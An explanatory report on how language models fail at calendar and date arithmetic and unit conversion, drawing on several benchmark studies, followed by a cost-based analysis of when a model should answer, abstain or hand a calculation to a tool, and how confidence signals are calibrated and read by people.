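Japanese official documents often count years by era. The count restarts at year 1 with each new era, usually when a new emperor takes the throne, so eras differ in length. Heisei ended on 30 April 2019 and Reiwa began the next day, so 2019 is both Heisei 31 and Reiwa 1.

Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Handle a Non-Gregorian Calendar?*, tested eleven models on the Japanese era calendar. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and five models trained mainly for Japanese converted single years from the Gregorian calendar almost perfectly. The team then gave the models dates from the last five years of an era and asked for the date ten years later, so the answer always fell in the next era.

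The date ten years after 19 September, Heisei 27 is 19 September, Reiwa 7. A model that only adds 10 gets Heisei 37, a year that never existed, and several models gave nonexistent years like this. Another model might subtract Heisei's 31 years from 37 and get Reiwa 6, which is also wrong because Heisei 31 and Reiwa 1 both fall in 2019. Models trained mainly on English often missed by exactly one year for this reason.

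Models were much less accurate when dates crossed between older Japanese eras. The Japanese model llm-jp-3-13b was right 99% of the time when dates crossed from Heisei to Reiwa and 82% from Showa to Heisei. On the two older transitions, in 1912 and 1926, all the Japanese and English models had low accuracy, and DeepSeek V3 also did poorly. For llm-jp-3-13b, accuracy had a correlation of 0.996 with how often years of the later era appeared in its training text, but with only four transitions, this is weak evidence that the frequency caused the difference.

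A model could avoid these failures with a simple method: convert the date to the Gregorian calendar, add ten years and convert it back. The better models could already do the conversions. But the prompts led models to answer at once, so the results only show how well they answer directly. The same models might do much better if they wrote out the three steps.

### How the date is written

Tokenization can split a date in awkward places, much as it groups the digits of long sums. Some tokenizers split 20250312 into 202, 503 and 12, so that no token holds the year or the month. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, measure this with the date fragmentation ratio:

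*F* = 0.10*S* + 0.10*D* + 0.05(*N* − *N*₀) + 0.30*θ*

*S* is 1 if the tokenizer splits a year, month or day, and 0 otherwise. *D* is 1 if it loses a separator such as a slash. *N* − *N*₀ is the number of extra tokens compared with a clean split. The last term, *θ*, is 0 when the tokens match those of a clean split and 1 when none do.

Llama 3 splits 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606, into 102, 716 and 06. A clean split would be 10, 27 and 1606. The tokenizer breaks up the date's parts, which adds 0.10 to the ratio, and none of its tokens match the clean split, which adds 0.30, for a total of 0.40. Token count and separators add nothing, because both splits have three tokens and the date has no separators to lose.

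The same team built DateAugBench, a set of 6,500 questions that present dates in different formats. The models in its main comparison, most of them small, recognised the same date in two formats with 88 to 97% accuracy, but their accuracy on date arithmetic was only 24 to 65%. Reading dates correctly is therefore poor evidence that a model can calculate with them.

Format and period both affected how well models could resolve dates. GPT-4o-mini got 71% right when dates had slashes, as in 14/03/2025, and 61% when the same digits ran together. It scored 62% on dates before 2000, 71% on dates from 2010 to 2025 and 58% on later ones. Across models and periods, accuracy tended to be lower when tokenizers broke dates up more (a correlation of −0.61). Rarity may explain part of this correlation, since tokenizers tend to break up unusual dates and models have also seen fewer of them.

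Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, extended this work to English, German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa. Their benchmark, MultiTempBench, turns 750 English questions into 15,000 by translating them and writing each date in four formats, including Islamic and Chinese lunar dates. The team tested 20 models, which answered without writing out their reasoning.

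Fragmentation mattered most in the languages with the least training text. In date arithmetic, its correlation with accuracy was −0.97 in Hausa and −0.89 in Arabic, but only −0.17 in English. Gemma 3's tokenizer keeps "October" whole but splits the Hausa "Oktoba" into three pieces. In English and Chinese, a better predictor of accuracy was how easily a probe could read calendar values, such as the year, from a model's activations.

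The paper also links fragmentation to failures in rarer calendars, but its measurements support this better for some calendars than for others. Most tokenizers split Chinese lunar dates more than Gregorian dates in Chinese, whereas for Islamic dates the difference varied with the language and tokenizer. The evidence on language is also limited, because the study included only two low-resource languages, Hausa and Arabic, and did not test the effect of changing a model's tokenizer. A tokenizer that splits Hausa badly often belongs to a model trained on little Hausa, so either the splitting or the lack of training data could cause the errors.

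### Isolated failures in a reliable range

Arithmetic problems get roughly harder as the number of digits grows, but no single measure ranks date questions this way. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) sorts its date questions into those within one month, those that cross month ends or leap days, and those that ask for weekdays or span several years. This order is reasonable, but the calendar and the way the date is written can each cause a model to fail as well. For example, a model may handle Gregorian dates in 2050 but fail on last week's date in another calendar.

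Some limits are single points with reliable answers on either side. Suppose a model treats every fourth year as a leap year but makes no other mistakes. If asked to add 10 days to every date from 2000 to 2199, it would fail on only ten of the 73,049 starting dates, 19 to 28 February 2100. Its overall accuracy would be 99.99%, and a test of 1,000 random dates would have only about a 13% chance of including any of those ten.

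A false leap-year rule that causes ten isolated failures in one task can cause far more in another, all beyond a clear boundary. If the model finds weekdays by counting from a known day in 2000 and includes a nonexistent 29 February 2100, it will be wrong on every date from 1 March 2100 onwards, which is about half the range.

Date reasoning can also break down around clock changes and week numbering. One minute after 1:59 can be 3:00 when clocks go forward in spring, and some clock times occur twice when they go back. Under the international standard for numbering weeks, 1 January 2021 belongs to week 53 of 2020. *When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) collects such cases in a benchmark called CivilTime-Bench and tests seven small or inexpensive models.

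GPT-5-nano did best, answering 73% of 500 naturally worded questions correctly, but it struggled with skipped hours. Weak points differed between models. In one comparison on computer-generated questions, Gemma 2 9B got 55% right on skipped hours, at most 3% on business days and none on week numbers. The benchmark concentrates on hard cases, so these scores are weak evidence of how the models handle ordinary dates.

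Training on many examples of these edge cases helped less than the initial scores suggested. After training on about 60,000 generated questions, four small models scored 75 to 87% on new questions from the same generator. On naturally worded questions, the three models with usable results scored only 37 to 45%. The models seem to have learned the generator's phrasing better than the rules, although some missing answers also lowered one model's score.

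### Errors and differences of convention

Some answers look wrong only because the person asking and the model count differently. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* gives 14 as the number of days between 25 February and 10 March 2024. Someone booking leave would count both the first and last day and get 15. A model that left out the leap day would get 13, but if it also counted both the first and last day, it would get 14 and the grader would mark it correct.

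Other disagreements come from the calendar or from how people write dates:

- Two years after 29 February 2024 could be 28 February or 1 March 2026. Software libraries differ on such cases, and *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024) warns that this matters in programs that apply laws.
- An Islamic date can differ by a day between regional authorities, as *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) notes. SPAN's answer key used one conversion library, so it could have marked a locally correct date as wrong.
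- "10,000 days before 5/4/2025" is 18 November 1997 if the date means 5 April, and 17 December 1997 if it means 4 May. DateAugBench accepts both answers.

Answer keys can also be faulty. CivilTime-Bench has 1,134 generated questions about clock times that may be ambiguous, and the key for 964 of them lists the same moment twice instead of two different moments. Scores on those questions are weak evidence of whether a model recognises a repeated hour.

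Han and Liu avoided many such disputes by choosing one convention wherever traditions differ and stating it in every question it affected. If a model still gives a different answer, it has made an error. Some answers, such as 29 February 2017 and Heisei 37, are wrong under any convention because those dates never existed.

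## Where does unit conversion break down?

Converting 5 kilometres to miles takes one short calculation, and current models can do far harder ones. But a model must also identify the units, recall the conversion factor, choose whether to multiply or divide, and report the answer in the unit requested. The table gives one possible mistake at each step.

| Step | Request | Correct answer | Mistake |
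|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the units | An American car's 10-gallon tank, in litres | 10 × 3.785 = 37.9 litres | Taking US gallons for imperial ones: 10 × 4.546 = 45.5 litres |
| Recall the factor or rule | A rise of 10 °C, in °F | 10 × 1.8 = 18 °F | Treating the rise as a temperature: 10 × 1.8 + 32 = 50 °F |
| Choose the direction | 5 kilometres in miles | 5 ÷ 1.609 = 3.1 miles | Multiplying instead: 5 × 1.609 = 8.0 miles |
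| Compute | 48 inches in centimetres | 48 × 2.54 = 121.92 cm | Losing a carry: 111.92 cm |
| Report in the requested unit | Four 250-millilitre bottles, in litres | 1,000 ml = 1 litre | Keeping the number and changing the label: 1,000 litres |

A calculator would prevent only the fourth mistake.

The size of an error can hint at its cause. A model that skips the conversion is off by the conversion factor, and one that converts in the wrong direction is off by the factor squared. For miles and kilometres, the answer is then about 1.6 or 2.6 times too large or too small, which may still look plausible. Most everyday metric factors are powers of ten, so the same mistakes only misplace the decimal point. Casting out nines doesn't catch a misplaced decimal point, just as it doesn't catch misaligned sums.

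### One quantity written in several ways

*Same Quantity, Different Answer* (Atta-Duncan, 2026) tested whether models give the same answer when a problem states the same quantity differently. A program generated 3,600 short word problems from six templates, then rewrote some of them in up to five ways: 1/2 for 0.5, 8.23 × 10³ for 8,230, 25% for 0.25, "twelve" for 12, and 200 centimetres for 2 metres. Each kind of rewriting covered 1,000 problems, for a total of 8,600 prompts. When the unit changed, the question still asked for the answer in the original unit, so the model had to convert.

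The five systems were open models: Qwen3.5-4B, two compressed versions of Qwen3.5-9B, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4. GPT-OSS-20B used a little reasoning, and the others ran with reasoning off. The table shows the share of correct answers after Atta-Duncan fixed a grading problem with scientific notation.

| System | Original form | Changed unit | Fraction | Scientific notation | Percentage | Number words |
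|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 99.3% | 99.8% | 91.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4-bit | 99.5% | 99.7% | 92.8% | 90.2% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8-bit | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.0% | 88.6% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.6% | 97.1% | 99.5% | 98.8% | 98.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 96.9% | 69.9% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 91.4% | 99.7% |

The first column covers all 3,600 problems and the others cover 1,000 each. On the 1,000 problems with a changed unit, Mistral Small 4 scored 98.0% before the change and 69.9% after it. It went from right to wrong on 288 problems and from wrong to right on seven. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller model, had almost no trouble with the same conversions.

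A single score on the original form does not show these weaknesses. The share of problems a system got right in every version ranged from 84.8% for Mistral Small 4 to 98.1% for GPT-OSS-20B. Systems gave the same wrong answer to every version of a problem at most 0.3% of the time.

### Errors by a power of ten

Of Mistral Small 4's 301 wrong answers after a unit change, 265 were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem asked for the total length in metres of 11 boards, each 330 centimetres long. The model worked out that 11 × 330 = 3,630 centimetres, then answered 3,630 metres instead of 36.3.

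Atta-Duncan suggests that the model often carried over a number in the smaller unit in this way, but this cannot explain all 265 errors. The test covered only conversions between centimetres and metres, millilitres and litres, and metres and kilometres, where the factors are 100 and 1,000. An answer off by a factor of 10 must have another cause, such as moving the decimal point the wrong number of places.

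The power-of-ten errors were also concentrated in two templates, which produced 253 of the 265. Mistral Small 4 got 61.0% right when it had to find a fraction of a container's capacity and 44.3% when it had to multiply a length, as in the boards problem. It got 98.0% right when it had to add volumes and 93.5% when it had to find the difference between two distances. Both volume templates convert between millilitres and litres, so the choice of units cannot explain the gap between 98.0% and 61.0%. The harder templates combine a conversion with a multiplication, but they may also differ in other ways, such as the range of numbers they use.

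The mode may matter too. Mistral Small 4's typical response to a changed unit was 11 tokens long, compared with 168 to 205 for the Qwen systems. When a problem contained fractions, its typical response was 109 tokens. The model may have failed at conversions partly because it answered them without working, as if they were easy, though the experiment did not test whether longer working would have helped.

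### Two lessons for measurement

A grading error made scientific notation look like a much worse problem than units. The parser, the program that extracts the answer from a response, accepted 1.494e4 but rejected 1.494 × 10^4, although the prompt had asked only for a number and a unit. The five systems initially scored between 0.5% and 34.7%. After Atta-Duncan converted the common ways of writing such numbers into a form the parser could read, the scores rose to between 88.6% and 99.6%. Most of the remaining failures by the two Qwen3.5-9B systems were responses that ran into the length limit.

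Mistral Small 4 shows how misleading the first scores were. Its score on scientific notation rose from 0.5% to 99.6%, because most of the answers were correct but in a format the parser had rejected. Its score on changed units stayed at 69.9%. Many of those answers were wrong but in an acceptable format, so software that checks only the format would accept "3630 meters".

A user without an answer key could also ask the same question in several forms and distrust the result if the answers differ. Atta-Duncan tested this on 120 problems, comparing three forms of the same quantity with three paraphrases that kept the numbers and units unchanged. The final answer was whichever one at least two of the three responses gave, or the first readable one if all three differed.

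Across all systems and settings, changing the form of the quantity produced disagreement in 122 of 1,200 cases. The final answer was wrong in only one of them, so the other 121 were false alarms. Paraphrasing produced 15 disagreements, all false alarms. False alarms can occur because one odd answer out of three is enough to raise an alarm, even when the other two are correct. Changing the form detected one more error than paraphrasing but raised about eight times as many false alarms. There were almost no wrong final answers to detect, so the experiment provides little evidence about which method would work better where errors are common.

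### Unit errors partway through a solution

A unit error can also come from outside the model, for example when one program passes a half-finished calculation to another. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the beginning of a solution to a school maths problem and asked them to finish it. In one condition, which used 100 problems, they switched the unit partway through.

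One problem asked how many minutes David would need to wash 64 windows if four take him 10 minutes. The original partial solution reached 160 minutes, and the altered version reached the equivalent 9,600 seconds. GPT-4o-mini converted the time to seconds and gave 9,600 as its final answer, although the question asked for minutes.

Average accuracy fell from 94.8% to 86.2% when the unit changed. Ministral 3B dropped from 83% to 50%, GPT-4o-mini from 97% to 77%, GPT-5.2 from 99% to 91%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 100% to 98%. With 100 problems, only the drops for Ministral 3B and GPT-4o-mini were statistically significant, and GPT-4o-mini's only by a lenient standard.

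False sums lowered accuracy by 18 points on average, more than changed units did, but they affected larger models much less than small ones. Model size made less difference when units were changed. Aravindan and Kejriwal report that models often corrected a false sum, whereas unit errors "frequently cascade silently". They give examples but do not count how often this happened.

The grading may also make the effect look larger than it is. Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that many of the questions never specify a unit for the answer. If a problem asks only how long a job will take, 9,600 seconds is as correct as 160 minutes, but the answer key accepts only one number. Even a successful response could involve a mistake. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected a partial solution that correctly gave 3 hours as 10,800 seconds, then went back to minutes and reached the expected answer.

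Earlier models had trouble with conversions even without such interference. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on 18 common units, with questions such as converting 856 grams to milligrams or adding 81 days to "4 days 387 hours". ChatGPT answered 48.0% of the English questions correctly, and 77.3% when the prompt told it to think step by step.

Xu and colleagues attribute most errors to mishandling the ratio between units, such as overlooking that a decimetre is ten centimetres. Yet telling ChatGPT the necessary ratios made little difference. When the prompt already included worked examples, adding the ratios lowered its accuracy from 79.7% to 76.0% in English and raised it from 72.7% to 73.7% in Chinese. The model may often have known the ratio and failed to apply it.

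### Which conversions fail

Accuracy in unit conversion depends more on the pair of units and the type of problem than on the size of the number. Large numbers can still cause errors in the multiplication step, because accuracy in arithmetic tends to fall as numbers get longer.

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, show how much a model's accuracy can depend on the unit. They asked seven open models for facts such as distances and food prices in different units. Exact estimates scored 100, and the score fell by one point for each percentage point of average error. For countries that use kilograms, Llama 3.3 70B scored 57 on food prices per kilogram but 29 on the same prices per pound. Its score for distances between cities was 75 in kilometres and about 71 in miles. When the team asked in Japanese for distances in *ken*, a traditional Japanese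 unit, the score was 80 points lower than for kilometres.

In these tests, the models gave only the final answer. Bui and colleagues then split the task into recalling the fact in its usual unit, recalling the conversion factor and doing the arithmetic. When the largest models worked through these steps, most of the gap disappeared. For currencies, a 72% drop in the score shrank to almost nothing. Smaller models recovered only part of the loss. The extra text raised the cost of an answer by roughly 180 to 300%.

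A model may not convert units if it can answer without converting. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked seven small and mid-sized models to say which of two quantities was larger without writing out any working. The numbers ranged from 0.001 to nearly 10,000. Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply when they were close. Comparisons that mixed metric and imperial units also tended to be harder than those within one system.

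In a comparison of 110 centimetres and 1.2 metres, the first quantity has the larger number but the second has the larger unit, so the two cues suggest different answers. Converting 1.2 metres to 120 centimetres shows that it is longer. With 50 centimetres and 70 metres, the second quantity has both the larger number and the larger unit, so a model can answer correctly without converting anything.

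The team tested how well such cues predicted the preferences of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, between metric lengths. For lengths within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained 2% of the variation in its preferences. Two cues, which number was larger and which unit was larger, together explained 76%. Changing the parts of the model's activations associated with these cues changed its answers, which is evidence that it uses them. These results cover quick comparisons, and a model that writes out a conversion may work differently.

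Words for large numbers cause similar trouble. Chinese has a word, *yi*, for 100 million, so 1,000 *yi* is 100 billion. *Investigating Numerical Translation with Large Language Models* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 8B translated a revenue of 1,000 *yi* dollars as $10 billion, but translated a profit of $50 million correctly in the same sentence. Larger models were not always more accurate. On large-number words from Chinese to English, the 8-billion-parameter model was right 87.3% of the time and the 70-billion version 82.7%.

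### Tenfold errors in medicine

A misplaced decimal point matters most where people act directly on the number. In October 2026, *MedPhysBench* (Nusrat, 2026) tested 12 models without tools on calculations that hospital physicists do, such as working out a radiation dose. The four best, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, scored between 99.3% and 100%.

These four models gave 2,100 answers, and the grader marked nine wrong. Four of the nine followed a professional report on points where the test questions were inaccurate or incomplete. The other five were real errors, and three of them were decimal slips that made a dose in a beam calibration ten times too large or too small. That is one tenfold error in every 700 answers, from models that the grader marked correct more than 99% of the time. Nusrat does not trace the slips to a particular step. A missed conversion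 between grays and centigrays, two units of radiation dose, would not explain them, because it would change the dose by a factor of 100.

Nusrat also had the models check a colleague's results, half of which contained a planted error. Five models caught at least 96.7% of the errors and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the correct results. Others did worse. When gpt-oss-120b was given only the final result, it flagged a quarter of the correct ones and gave a wrong replacement value for each.

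Code does not remove unit errors either. *From Scores to Steps* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 940 clinical calculations and used another language model to classify the errors. One category, unit conversion, includes treating a creatinine level of 134 micromoles per litre as 134 milligrams per decilitre. The correct figure is about 1.5 milligrams per decilitre, so the value is off by a factor of 88. The table shows how many errors Llama 3.1 8B made.

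| Method | Arithmetic errors | Unit conversion errors |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 426 | 204 |
| Code | 91 | 181 |
| Looking up the formula | 318 | 107 |
| Looking up the formula and using code | 74 | 83 |

Using code removed most of the arithmetic errors but few of the unit errors, because a program will multiply 134 by any number it is given, and the model still has to detect that the units don't match. Looking up the formula with its units nearly halved the unit errors.

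The program itself can also apply the wrong factor. *Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (2026) describes a tool that converted a dose of one steroid into an equivalent dose of another. The system correctly read the patient's drug as hydrocortisone, but the tool searched the name for "cortisone" first, found it inside "hydrocortisone", and applied the factor for cortisone, a different drug. It returned 4.89 milligrams instead of 6.029.

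## What should a model do on each side of the boundary?

Whether a model should answer, abstain or call a tool depends on how likely it is to be right and how costly a mistake would be. A simple scoring system makes the choice precise. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how much the user minds errors. If the model has a probability *p* of being right, answering has an expected score of

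*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Answering pays only when this is above 0, the score for abstaining. Multiplying by 1 − *t* turns the condition into *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to

*p* > *t*

So *t* is the accuracy the use requires, and the competence boundary lies where the accuracy profile falls below it. A wrong answer loses 1 point at *t* = 0.5, 9 points at 0.9 and 99 points at 0.99. A user who sets *t* at 0.9 judges that one wrong answer cancels out nine right ones.

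The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow published a general version in 1970 for classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. As *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) explains, Chow's threshold depends on the costs of rejecting a question, getting it right and getting it wrong. A classifier should answer only if its chance of error is below

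(cost of rejecting − cost of being right) / (cost of being wrong − cost of being right)

With *t* = 0.9, declining to answer has a loss of 0, a right answer has a loss of −1 (a gain of 1), and a wrong answer has a loss of 9. The formula gives an error threshold of 1/10, so the model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Later research on selective prediction, which El-Yaniv and Wiener formalised in 2010, describes the same trade-off with two quantities. Coverage is the share of questions a model answers, and risk is its error rate on those it answers. According to *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026), the aim is to keep risk low without losing too much coverage, or to maximise coverage within a set level of risk.

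The invented model from the start, which gets 99% of short sums and 10% of long ones right, scores much better if it abstains on the long ones. If it answers all 1,000 requests at *t* = 0.9, it earns 812 points for correct answers and loses 9 × 188 = 1,692 for wrong ones. Its total is −880, which is worse than the 0 it would get by refusing every request. If it abstains only on the long sums, its coverage is 80%, its risk is 1% and its score is 792 − 72 = 720.

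### Adding a tool

A tool gives the model an alternative that may be better than abstaining. Suppose it returns the right answer 99% of the time and each call costs 0.05 points in time and money. At *t* = 0.9, calling it has an expected score of

0.99 − (0.01 × 9) − 0.05 = 0.85

Answering directly has an expected score of 10*p* − 9, which exceeds 0.85 only when *p* is above 98.5%. Having the tool raises the threshold for answering directly from 90% to 98.5%. A model that is 95% likely to be right should answer directly if it has no tool and call the tool if it has one.

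The table gives the invented model's total score on 1,000 requests under five policies.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything directly | 812 | 188 | 0 | −880 |
| Abstain on everything | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Answer short sums, abstain on long ones | 792 | 8 | 200 | 720 |
| Use the tool for everything | 990 | 10 | 0 | 850 |
| Answer short sums, use the tool for long ones | 990 | 10 | 0 | 890 |

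The best choice changes if the tool is missing, slow or often wrong. All the cases below keep *t* at 0.9.

| State of the tool | Expected score of a call | Answer directly if *p* is above | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 99% of the time, cost 0.05 | 0.85 | 98.5% | Call the tool |
| Missing | None | 90% | Abstain |
| Slow, cost 0.5 | 0.40 | 94% | Call the tool |
| Very slow, cost 1 | −0.10 | 90% | Abstain |
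| Right 95% of the time, cost 0.05 | 0.45 | 94.5% | Call the tool |
| Right 80% of the time, cost 0.05 | −1.05 | 90% | Abstain |

Whether a tool is reliable enough depends on its use. At *t* = 0.99, calling the tool that is right 99% of the time scores −0.05, slightly worse than abstaining. A payroll office that requires 99.9% accuracy would need a more reliable tool or a person to check the results. If the tool is a calculator, most of the 1% of errors would come from the model entering the wrong numbers or miscopying the result.

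The tool's accuracy can also vary across the range. In the clinical calculations that Wang and colleagues tested, using code removed most of Llama 3.1 8B's arithmetic errors but only about a tenth of its unit conversion errors. A model that treated its code as equally reliable for both would rely on it too much for unit conversions.

Abstaining can have its own penalty, which may differ between requests. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule that allows for this. If a user has no other way to get an answer, an abstention might score −0.5 instead of 0. At *t* = 0.9 and with no tool, the model should then answer whenever it is more than 85% likely to be right.

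### When the probability is only an estimate

A model can only estimate its chance of being right. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when these estimates are inexact. One alternative in the survey is to choose the threshold using the classifier's measured rates of correct and incorrect decisions. For addition, a tester could try each number of digits as a cut-off on sums with known answers, and keep the cut-off that scores best.

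The model's estimate of its accuracy doesn't have to be precise. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If the threshold is 80%, it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 88% or 96%. The invented model could estimate its accuracy at 93% on short sums and 40% on long ones, be wrong about both figures, and still make the right choice at *t* = 0.9.

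Mistakes close to the threshold also lose few points. Answering a question with an 89% chance of being right loses only 0.1 points on average compared with abstaining, while answering one with a 10% chance loses 8. The model therefore mainly needs to avoid mistaking questions far beyond its boundary for easy ones.

A model's chance of being right can also change as it writes an answer. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, compare abstaining before an answer begins, partway through, and after it is complete. Abstaining at the outset saves the most computation, but it is often hard to predict from the question alone where the model will go wrong. Their method estimates the chance of success after each token and stops the model when that estimate falls below the value of a fallback, such as a person or a stronger model.

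They score a right answer 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention somewhere in between. This leads to the same rule as the scoring above, because multiplying the earlier scores by 1 − *t* and adding *t* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for an abstention.

The team trained a small probe to estimate a model's chance of success and tested it on two models. On olympiad problems, Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it abstained on 90%, it got 64% of the rest right, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. Qwen2.5's accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

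These gains come with much lower coverage. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3 would answer ten and get about six right, while withholding about ten answers that would have been right. Its 64% accuracy on those ten would still be far too low for a user who needs 90%. Davidov and colleagues prove that their rule never does worse on average than always answering, but the proof assumes a perfect estimate of the chance of success. Stopping as soon as the chance looks poor can be a mistake if the model would have recovered later.

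### Why average calibration is not enough

For the invented model, a constant confidence of 81% is calibrated on average, but it is 18 points too low for short sums and 71 points too high for long ones.

Suppose the user sets *t* at 0.8, so a wrong answer loses 4 points. If the model gives 81% confidence on every request, it is just above the threshold, so it answers everything and scores 812 − 752 = 60 per thousand requests. If it instead gave 99% confidence on short sums and 10% on long ones, it would abstain on the long ones and score 792 − 32 = 760. Both sets of figures are calibrated on average, but the second scores 700 points more.

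The constant confidence of 81% also stops being calibrated when the mix of requests changes. If half the sums are long, overall accuracy falls to 54.5%, so the model's confidence is about 27 points too high. It would still answer everything, and its score at *t* = 0.8 would fall to −1,275. If it instead gave 99% for short sums and 10% for long ones, it would stay calibrated and score 475.

What a user needs is local calibration, meaning that confidence matches accuracy within each part of the range:

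P(correct | stated confidence = *p*, part of the range) = *p*

How finely to divide the range depends on where the errors are. If a model treated every fourth year as a leap year and added 10 days to each date in 2100, it would get ten of the 365 dates wrong. A confidence of 97% on every date would be calibrated for the year as a whole, but the model would get all the dates from 19 to 28 February wrong and the rest right. Similarly, a single figure for sums of 60 to 63 digits would hide GPT-5's better results when the number of digits is a multiple of three.

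### What a person or a program can do with each signal

A signal that helps a person may be useless to software, which often needs a number or a fixed code. The table compares six kinds of signal.

| Signal | Example | What a person can do | What software can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | "3,216, with 70% confidence" | Compare it with the accuracy they need | Apply a threshold and adjust it for each use |
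| Verbal hedge | "I think it's 3,216" | Decide to check the answer | Very little unless it can interpret the wording |
| Stated valid range | "Reliable for sums of up to 20 digits" | Take longer sums elsewhere | Send longer sums to another program before calling the model |
| Approximate answer with error bounds | "3,200, give or take 2%" | Use it as an estimate | Check whether another result falls within the bounds |
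| Abstention | "I can't work this out reliably" | Look for another source | Start a fallback, if the abstention has a fixed form |
| Handoff | A result from a calculator | Use the answer and inspect the calculation | Record the inputs and run the calculation again |

A probability is the most flexible signal because each user can apply a different threshold to the same answer. One program might accept anything above 80% while another requires 99%. Both depend on local calibration, without which a precise-looking figure such as 81% can be misleading.

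Verbal hedges are natural in conversation but vague. "I think" could mean 60% to one reader and 90% to another. A hedge on every answer, like a constant 81%, also gives the reader no reason to check one sum rather than another.

A stated range is especially useful before anyone asks a question. It suits a task whose accuracy falls steadily as inputs get longer, but it would have to be specific to a model and mode. Even then it can be wrong, because rewording a request can move the limit, as Sato found for multiplication. A simple range also describes date reasoning poorly, because a model can fail on ten days in February 2100 and be right on every date around them.

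Error bounds work when a model's mistakes are small. When Qwen3.5-2B got a multiplication wrong, its answer was off by only 1.1% on average, so a range of 2% either side would often contain the right answer. Bounds are much less suitable for unit conversion, where Mistral Small 4 was often wrong by a factor of 10, 100 or 1,000. They also don't help someone who needs an exact figure. For example, a range of 2% either side of 3,200 contains the correct product of 67 and 48, which is 3,216, but it also contains wrong answers such as 3,236.

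Abstention prevents a wrong answer but leaves the user without one. When software reads the output, how the model abstains matters as much as when. A program written to read a number may crash if it receives an apology instead, or it may extract a number from the apology and treat it as the result. A separate field that marks the answer as missing avoids both problems.

When a model hands a task to a tool, the user gets an answer and a record of how the tool produced it, but the record helps only if someone or something checks it. A calculator's arithmetic may be correct even though one of the inputs was in the wrong unit. A model can also combine signals, such as a calculator's result and a probability that the inputs were right.

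### How people read a model's confidence

A well-calibrated signal can still fail if people misread it. UC Irvine (2025) describes a study in which a team led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers measured the calibration gap, the difference between people's confidence in a language model's answer and the model's own confidence in it. If a model were 60% confident in an answer and readers thought it 80% likely to be right, the gap would be 20 points. The team also measured the discrimination gap, the difference between how well people and models could tell right answers from wrong ones.

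The experiments used multiple-choice and short-answer questions. When people saw the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate how accurate the answers were. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the models' internal confidence.

This suggests that verbal hedges can work if they vary with the model's confidence. It also suggests that showing long calculations is risky, because readers might trust a wrong total if it follows a page of neatly written carries. The study did not focus on long arithmetic, so the effect there could be larger or smaller. Hedging this way also requires the model's internal confidence to track its accuracy. If a model is as confident on long sums as on short ones, wording that matches its confidence will be overconfident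 on the long ones too.

These findings are more worrying because, in the experiment that Futurism described, participants who consulted ChatGPT usually followed its advice even when it was wrong. A weak hedge may not make such users check a result, so an abstention or a handoff would be safer for them.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish documents describing how their models should behave, and both want models to be open about uncertainty. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced a new version of its document, the Model Spec, organised around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

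The version OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Hedging therefore made a wrong answer less bad, but still worse than no answer.

The ranking has no numbers, so suppose the five outcomes score 1, 0.8, 0, −4 and −9, from best to worst. A model should then answer confidently if it is more than about 96% likely to be right, hedge if it is between 83% and 96%, and abstain if it is below 83%. Hedging is therefore useful where accuracy falls gradually, but a model that is 90% likely to get a long sum wrong should abstain rather than give a hedged answer.

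In 2025, OpenAI advised its models to express uncertainty whenever their doubts would, or should, change what the user does, and to be more explicit when the doubt or the stakes were greater. It told them to use everyday phrases such as "I think" by default, and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. For uncertain quantities, it recommended round numbers, words such as "about" and, where suitable, a range.

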